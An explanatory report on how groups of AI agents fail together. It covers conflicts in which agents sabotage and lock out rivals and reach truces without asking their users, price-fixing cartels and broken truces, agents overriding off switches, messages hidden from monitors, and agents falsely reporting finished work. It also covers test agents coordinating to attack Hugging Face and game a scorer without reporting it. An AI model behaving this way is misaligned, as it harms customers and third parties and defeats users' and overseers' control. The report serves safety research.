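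By 2026, much stronger models were working in larger groups. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual computer, but all had the same instructions. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

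Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview. The last three rows of the table are calculations from Anthropic's figures, and they treat its "roughly half" outside the core code as exactly half.

| | Swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
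| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in the core code | about 133 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The totals of 266 flaws for the swarm and 21 for the independent agents are not directly comparable, because the swarm used about four times as many tokens and could look anywhere, whereas the independent agents were told to concentrate on each project's core directories. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so after the 6.5 million tokens the independent agents used, it would have found about 64, of which about 32 were in the core code. Comparing those 32 with the independent agents' 21 reduces the swarm's lead from almost 13 times as many flaws to about 1.5 times. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on the core code.

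The table understates how efficiently the swarm searched the core, because it used some of its 27 million tokens on code outside it. But each method was run only once, and with only 21 flaws on one side, luck could account for a fair part of the gap.

The swarm's main advantage may have been the freedom to choose where to look. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A fairer test of cooperation would give independent agents the same code to search and the same number of tokens, but no forum. The choice of model also mattered. A swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

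Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The swarm found many more flaws overall but missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. That is a reason to use both methods when securing these projects.

### Building a game in 12 hours

Software development is harder to divide among agents than the search for flaws, where an agent that misses something doesn't spoil the others' work, because one agent's change to the code can break another's. Anthropic tested this by giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents again had their own computers and a forum, along with a shared code repository.

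Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions. One set told the agents to form teams, another specified roles such as programming and play-testing, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people and had incomprehensible controls.

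The way the agents worked together varied much more. An agent proposes a change to shared code in a pull request, which takes effect when someone merges it. Anthropic measured the proportion of pull requests that the swarm merged, and how much code the agents shared. For each file, an agent's code sharing is the proportion that others wrote, and files in which the agent wrote more count for more. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its score is

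(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A score near zero means that the agent worked almost entirely in its own files.

| Model | Merging | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Fell steeply in larger swarms; with 80 agents, 876 pull requests opened and few closed | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.6 | Fell steeply in larger swarms; with 80 agents, 980 opened and few closed | Same pattern as Sonnet 4.6 |
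| Opus 4.8 | Most merged, even with 80 agents | Very low |
| Mythos Preview | Most merged, even with 80 agents | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged, even with 80 agents | Relatively high |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge rates, but they avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of one another's files, so merge rate alone would overstate how well they collaborated. Only Sonnet 5 both merged often and shared a fair amount of work relative to the other models, although every model shared little in absolute terms.

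Identical agents can also get in one another's way before they write anything. In an early version of the test, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created separate lines of work under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Later swarms had the forum, the roles and the chief executive to help them divide the job, but still produced no game worth playing. The smallest swarm had 10 agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent working alone for 12 hours would have made a better game.

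## How interacting agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The agents in Anthropic's game-building test all had the same goal and still interfered with one another. Agents can also fail because their instructions clash, or because they cooperate when they are supposed to compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

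| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars pull over to different sides and block an ambulance |
| Conflict | Partly opposed | Yes | Fishing fleets empty a lake they share |
| Collusion | Usually partly opposed, sometimes the same | No | Rival shops agree to keep prices high |

Hammond and colleagues tested the first example by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model had learned its own country's rules, and the failures came from pairing models with different rules.

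They define conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. This includes overfishing as well as war. They cite a test in which language models shared resources such as fish and pasture. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents act on those incentives more effectively.

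They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. The examples in this table are partly theirs and partly invented.

| Risk factor | How it leads to failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another doesn't, and may have a reason to hide it | A buyer can't trust what the seller says about a used car |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection changes the whole group's behaviour | Agents pass on one agent's error until most of them rely on it |
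| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour agents that behave badly | Shops keep whichever pricing agent earns the most |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | A truce fails because neither side can bind itself |
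| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate pricing programs together act like a cartel |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attack | Agents hide messages to one another in ordinary text |

Several of these factors can contribute to one failure. Two agents might come into conflict because each is unsure of the other's goals, escalate because each reacts to the other's last move, and fail to reach an agreement because neither trusts the other's promises.

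### Copies that make the same mistake

Two copies of a language model with the same instructions and tools often go about a job the same way, while two people usually wouldn't. For example, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. Anthropic also ran a writing workshop with no set subject, and several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the agents in a swarm each had to create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

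Agents that make similar choices are more likely to fail together. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a bad decision, so three go wrong on average. If they decide independently, the chance that more than half go wrong at once is about 1 in 270 million. If they all decide alike, it is 10%, and voting doesn't help then because all the voters make the same mistake.

The most extreme result came from a test where agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about 1 in 20,000. Asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, this would be closer to conflict than to miscoordination, because each agent was trying to get its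 own jobs through. Anthropic, however, presents it as a result of conformity.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, such as how often to send requests. Whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates.

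### Whom to believe

A team also has to combine what its members know, which can fail when an agent accepts a teammate's false claim or ignores a correct one.

Anthropic tested the first error with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, so it could find out only by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted the others'. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

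The second test used a "hidden profile", a type of problem from research on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held other facts that together favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

| | Right option won the vote |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
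| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents of any other model tested | 17% to 36% |

After a discussion, most models did worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With 400 runs per model, luck can't explain this. The models solved the problem easily when one agent had all the facts. People in groups often keep quiet about what only they know, or don't press the point once the others seem to agree. Anthropic sees the same pattern in these agents.

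Making agents more sceptical to fix the first error makes the second one worse. To see why, suppose an agent counts each fact it knows as 1 point and each fact it has only heard from a colleague as w points, where w measures its trust.

- In the hidden profile, the agent knows three facts for option A and one for option B. Its colleagues truthfully report three more for B. The agent picks B, the right answer, if 1 + 3w is more than 3, which means that w must be above 2/3.
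- In the second situation, the agent knows two facts for A, and a liar reports three invented facts for B. The agent avoids the trap only if 3w is less than 2, which means that w must be below 2/3.

| Trust in colleagues, w | Hidden profile: A v. B | Liar: A v. B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 v. 2.5, wrong | 2 v. 1.5, right |
| 0.8 | 3 v. 3.4, right | 2 v. 2.4, wrong |

No single value of w solves both problems, so an agent has to trust some sources more than others, for example by lowering w for a scout whose reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can reduce one error without increasing the other.

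People have more than their own judgement to help them decide whom to believe. A merchant who lies loses customers, and a court gives less weight to a witness with something to gain. Anthropic points out that agents often have no reputation to lose and no colleague who will remember them. A record of each agent's past accuracy could supply a reputation, though it would do little for agents that meet only once.

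### Three agents with clashing instructions

The agents in those tests had a common goal. To study conflict, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the backend software of one service in a new programming language, with a different language for each copy. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. It ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

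All the models soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the rest, by shutting down rival programs, locking one another out of the computer and disguising their own activity. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- truce: all three agents agree on a way to end the conflict
- force: one agent shuts the others out
- withdrawal: all but one agent give up and refuse to escalate
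- no settlement

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, which Anthropic attributes to the models repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

In many of the truces, agents worked out that their colleagues simply had different orders. They apologised in written notes, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

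The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs of both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. In a hospital's booking system, the lockout would have affected patients long before the truce. More capable models can take forceful action faster, and Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve conflicts doesn't simply grow with other abilities.

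Agents can also agree to a truce without consulting the users who instructed them. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the software performed in each language. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the work their users had asked for. This was a sensible way to end the conflict, but arguably the users should have decided whether to drop their requests.

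Anthropic describes a trade-off between autonomy and oversight. An agent that stops to ask a person at every obstacle would rarely start a conflict like this, but it would get much less done. In this test, the useful moment to stop was when the agent first found that someone else was changing the same software.

### When a price agreement holds

In collusion, agents cooperate successfully in a way that harms other people. Pricing is the standard example. Anthropic used a game named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which several sellers offer the same product and each sets a price every round. In the simplest version, all the customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price share them.

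If the game lasts one round, every seller has a reason to undercut the others slightly until the price is close to cost. But if the game repeats, the others can punish a seller who undercuts them. Suppose n sellers agree on a high price that earns them a total profit of M each round, or M/n each. If anyone undercuts that price, they all respond with a permanent price war in which nobody makes a profit.

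As before, let γ be the discount factor for each round of delay. A seller who keeps to the agreement expects

M/n × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = M / (n(1 − γ))

A seller who undercuts by a cent takes nearly all of M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is therefore at least as good if

M / (n(1 − γ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For example, suppose three sellers pay 10 per unit, agree on a price of 16 and have 100 customers per round. Together they earn a profit of 600 per round, or 200 each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, the agreement is worth 200 / 0.3 = 667 to each seller, which is more than the roughly 600 a seller could earn by undercutting the others. With γ = 0.6, the agreement is worth only 500, so undercutting is more profitable.

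| Sellers | Lowest γ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 7/8 |

The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round. Three sellers can then sustain the agreement if the game's expected length is at least three rounds, and eight sellers can if it is at least eight. More sellers make collusion harder because each gets a smaller share of the profit from the agreement, while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

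The formula assumes that sellers notice undercutting immediately and that nobody knows when the game will end. If everyone knows which round is last, they all undercut in it because no punishment can follow. The threat of punishment then can't deter undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start.

Even when the agreement can hold, sellers may not reach it, because a permanent price war is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between. Sellers can easily choose one of these if they can talk. Otherwise they have to work it out from one another's prices.

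### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A program rewarded for profit may learn to collude without being told to, because high prices are profitable as long as its rivals keep theirs high too. Hammond and colleagues report that Calvano and others (2020) and Klein (2021) showed that programs using independent reinforcement learning can learn to collude in simple simulated markets.

There is also evidence from a real market. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in local markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The larger rise with two stations fits the formula, in which two sellers need the least patience. This is stronger evidence of harm than a simulation because real drivers paid the prices. It reveals less about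 the cause, because researchers can't tell from margins what each program had learned, while in a simulation they can watch how a seller responds to undercutting.

In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues could cite only a few studies of collusion among language models, including one by Fish and others (2024). *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a later experiment in which models acting as traders had a single goal, to maximise their total profit, and an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels. One seller proposed that all sellers ask 63, the most that buyers would pay, and that nobody undercut.

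Anthropic's pricing game had three to eight sellers, each with the same wholesale cost of 10 and each seeking its own profit. When the sellers could communicate through a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One seller argued in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the sellers, but they could still see a public list of prices, and they matched one another to the penny. Anthropic also counts this as collusion. Equal prices alone don't establish collusion, because fierce competition also pushes sellers to the same price, close to their cost. The margin above their cost of 10 is a better measure.

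Identical models may find this kind of silent agreement easier. If sellers run on the same model and see the same list, each can expect the others to choose as it does. Hammond and colleagues describe a decision-theory argument that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate for this reason. But similar agents can also all defect, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Collusion of this kind is harder to police. Competition law has traditionally distinguished explicit agreements from tacit ones, but Hammond and colleagues note that this distinction may not hold for agents that communicate in unfamiliar ways. Reading the agents' messages may not reveal collusion. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, without being trained to do so.

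In both language-model experiments, though, the instructions mentioned only profit. The auction's prompts even described the agent as a pure execution algorithm. Since an agreement can be the most profitable strategy in a repeated game, these tests mostly measure whether a model will refuse to fix prices when its instructions don't forbid it. They are weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if its owner had told it to obey competition law.

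### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, built a more detailed market. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with disruptions. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Futurism.

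Competing agents can also fix prices. Sherry reports in *An AI Ran a Simulated Vending Machine Business* that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with its competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

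Agreements often didn't last. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a match between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in which all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

At $2.15, each bottle earns 65 cents. With customers split evenly among three machines, a seller averages about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location. If one seller cuts its price to $2.14 and all the customers switch to its machine, it earns 64 cents on every bottle, almost three times as much, until the others respond.

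The Arena's rules may encourage such betrayals. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt in which agents are told that only the most profitable will continue after a year and the rest will be shut down. A cartel that raises everyone's profit equally doesn't change the ranking, so an agreement is most useful to an agent that gets its rivals to raise their prices and then undercuts them. The fixed end after a year also weakens the threat of punishment, as in the pricing game with a known last round.

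TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, ignoring refunds and breaking truces. Breaking a price truce is dishonest towards the other sellers but gives customers cheaper drinks. A single count of misconduct that included both forming and breaking cartels would mix behaviour that harms customers with behaviour that benefits them.

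Andon Labs and Anthropic each offer a partial explanation for the differences between models. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted much more with other agents overall. Anthropic found that a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to misbehaviour, and it left that part out for Opus 4.8.

The change had a drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model is markedly more honest when working as an agent, but somewhat less resistant to prompt injections. A review of that document, *Claude Opus 4.8*, also found the model weaker in adversarial situations and gives the missing training as the likely reason. Training an agent to deal with dishonest competitors may therefore also teach it to use some of their methods.

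This doesn't fully explain the cartels, because Opus 4.8 still joined some without that training, and Fable 5, a later model, seems to have joined more. When Opus 4.8 declined, its reasons were more about consequences than ethics. In one example from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that avoids collusion only because it might be punished could behave differently where punishment seems unlikely.

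### Staged tests and a live one

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and this can make their behaviour better or worse. In the vending simulations, Opus 4.8 sometimes excused misconduct because it affected no real people, but at other times it considered what punishments the simulation might include. When Anthropic recreated real security incidents from 2026 in simulation, its models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far those results apply to the real world. The vending results could overstate or understate how often the same models would fix prices in a real shop.

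The use of identical models affects the three failures differently. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. This limits the conformity results most, but they still matter because many of the products described earlier run several copies of one model on one task. In the conflict test, the contradictory instructions would still clash if the models were different, but a mixed group might find it harder to reach a truce, because a Mythos 5 agent would no longer be negotiating with copies of itself. Collusion depends least on identical models, since sellers running models from three companies agreed on a price in the Arena, although one broke the agreement at once.

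Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents in a more realistic setting in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Their six agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6, ran around the clock. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and a memory that lasted between conversations, and could talk to people and other agents in group chats. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

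The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Unsafe practices spread between agents, and agents also passed on libellous claims.

In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it eventually reset its whole email account. It lost access to its mail and didn't properly check that the password was gone. This failure was between an agent and a person, so it doesn't fit any of the three categories of failure between agents. But another agent could have sent the same requests, and Ash had no reliable way to tell whose requests it should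 follow.

Shapira and colleagues tested the agents in a live but atypical setting. They gave the agents unrestricted access to their own computers and let strangers talk to them, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software they used. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. This left fewer opportunities for the long agent-to-agent exchanges in which Anthropic's sellers and programmers ran into trouble.

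The study didn't try to estimate how often such failures happen. Twenty experts looking for weaknesses will find more of them in two weeks than ordinary users would, and one successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Estimating the failure rate would also require a record of ordinary conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong.

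## Whether safe agents make a safe group

The two driving models that blocked an ambulance failed only as a pair. Safety often isn't compositional, meaning that a group can be unsafe even if every member is safe. Suppose a server can handle 5,000 requests a second, and each agent sends it no more than 10. One agent is harmless, but 1,000 agents can send 10,000 requests a second and crash the server.

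Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that a group can have dangerous abilities that no member has. One of his examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and other copies of Claude carried them out. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately can miss such a campaign, because the harm is visible only in the combined records.

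### Agents that would each wait for permission

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether a group of corrigible agents is corrigible too. They started from a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a single agent can act immediately, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off.

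Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −3. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent waits, a person who knows the true value will allow the action if it is worth +4 and block it if it is worth −3, so waiting is worth 2 on average. The agent does better by waiting, even though it expects the action to be good.

People make mistakes, so in the model the person approves an action worth u with probability

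e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent that expects 0.48 waits, but one that expects 0.55 acts because the person's mistakes would do more harm than their judgement does good. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes a similar point about a related model, in which small changes, such as a penalty on human feedback, can stop an agent from deferring.

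In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. The campaigns are worth u₁ and u₂ if they run alone. If both run, they split a budget and are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ together. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. The table gives the result agent 1 expects, then the result agent 2 expects. "Launches" means the agent launches without asking, which overrides the manager's off switch.

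| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent prefers to wait if the other cancels (0.49 versus 0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and launching prevents this. Both agents expect a worse result when both launch than when both wait.

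A preference of 0.01 for waiting looks suspiciously thin, and 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. The result doesn't depend on that, though. Agrawal and colleagues show that when agent 2 launches, agent 1 waits only if the value its own launch adds passes the single-agent test. Here that value is

(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16 and it launches. The same calculation for both agents shows that launching together remains an equilibrium whenever each expects a gain of more than 0.30 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other's, though it may no longer be the only equilibrium.

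The shared budget causes the problem. With separate budgets, the two campaigns together would be worth u₁ + u₂, and agent 1's launch would add u₁ whatever agent 2 did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when values add up like this, a group of any number of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. The exception is narrow, because a bonus for running both campaigns can break it. With a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign would expect 0.55 and launch.

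An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues uses a different game, in which two countries' agents respond to a cyber threat. Each agent gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting together and acting together are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each agent expects of the other, and a credible promise to wait would solve the problem. In the advertising game, such a promise wouldn't hold, because agent 1 gets 0.41 by breaking it and 0.39 by keeping it.

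These small models assume that agents decide at the same moment, can't communicate, calculate expected values exactly, and can override their off switches. They show that the incentive can exist, but not how often language models face it or act on it.

### Organisations of language models

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to one language-model agent and to an organisation of agents with different roles, all running on the same model.

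Ten of the jobs, such as raising a regional bank's profits, were for a consultancy. The team based these on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software projects. One was a news recommender that gets more views by recommending false stories, and the other was a hospital system that saves money by treating fewer patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

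With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, an automatic grader scored ethics from 1 to 7 using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher, and still 2.27 points higher after excluding refusals to do the job, which count as perfectly ethical. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also preferred those from single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

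The records suggest two causes. A manager divided the job into parts, and agents with a narrow part, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole job. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. A single agent has to check its own plans, but in the news project one agent wrote a plan that maximised false stories and asked another to review it. The reviewer approved the plan, even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

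The newer Claude Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. Scores in this table run from 0 to 1, and each figure is the organisation's score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
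| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

Better training of the individual model can therefore carry over to a group, but it didn't for the news recommender. The business advantage also disappeared wherever the ethics gap did. Shen and colleagues chose jobs in which improving business results tends to make the work less ethical, so part of the original gap may have arisen because the organisations of agents pursued the business goal more effectively. That would still matter to a company using them, because the extra profit would come with extra harm.

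The result also varies by developer. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, but the team found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without colleagues, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The study gives good evidence that an organisation can behave worse than its members would alone, but weak evidence about how common this is.

### When every copy fails at once

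Copies of a model can fail together without interacting, like the 30 agents in the earlier example that all made the same decision. The table compares 100 agents that fail independently with 100 that all fail in the same situations, where every agent fails 1% of the time.

| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 1% |
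| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

Testing one agent gives the same 1% failure rate whether the agents fail independently or all together. Identical agents cause fewer incidents, but each incident involves all of them. A company using identical agents could go a long time without trouble and then lose every agent's work in an afternoon.

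Whether copies of a language model behave like the second column depends on what causes the 1% failure rate. A model picks its words partly at random. If this randomness makes it fail in 1 of every 100 attempts at the same task, its copies will mostly fail at different times. But if the model reliably fails in 1 of every 100 situations, copies that share one of those situations will fail together.

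Even partly correlated failures can make it much more likely that all the agents in a group fail at once. Suppose a shared trigger makes all 100 agents fail 0.5% of the time, and otherwise each fails independently about 0.5% of the time. Each agent still fails 1% of the time overall, but the chance that all 100 fail together is 0.5%. That chance would be 1% if the agents always failed together and almost zero if they failed independently.

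Anderson applies this to agents that behave well in general but misbehave in a particular context, for example when they have a strong drive to pass a test. Many agents at an AI company may work on the same body of code, so one feature of that code could trigger this misbehavior in all of them. He argues that developers can't rule out a sudden mass failure just by showing that a model has no lasting harmful goal.

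The same reasoning applies to monitors. If an agent misbehaves 1% of the time and an independent monitor misses 10% of cases, 0.1% of the agent's actions are both harmful and undetected. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and approves everything it does, the figure is 1%. Anderson recommends monitors that run on a different model, ideally from a different family.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

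In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve.

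Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI. Their report describes a group of agents that divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

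Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board before the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

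The test was far from ordinary use in several ways:

- The agents' assigned task was to exploit software, and they operated under reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.
- About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The test's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the permitted way.
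- OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once, and many ran for days.

Anderson thinks the group probably made its members behave worse. Agents cited their peers as a reason to continue and used methods that others had shared. METR also believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

However, Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were only 6% of them. The 90% who joined the attack therefore came from a group that was already misbehaving, and they may have used their peers as an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. That would also help explain why nobody reported it. To measure the group's influence, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same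 tasks with and without a shared board.

The investigators had six days to read over a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

Anderson also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of another developer's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, coordinating across test runs that same summer, although he considers that case less serious.

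### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson expects groups that escape control to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- An agent with a large goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others.
- If agents in a group pick up new goals, those with ambitious ones have more reason to spread them.
- When developers shut groups down, the ones that survive will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden.

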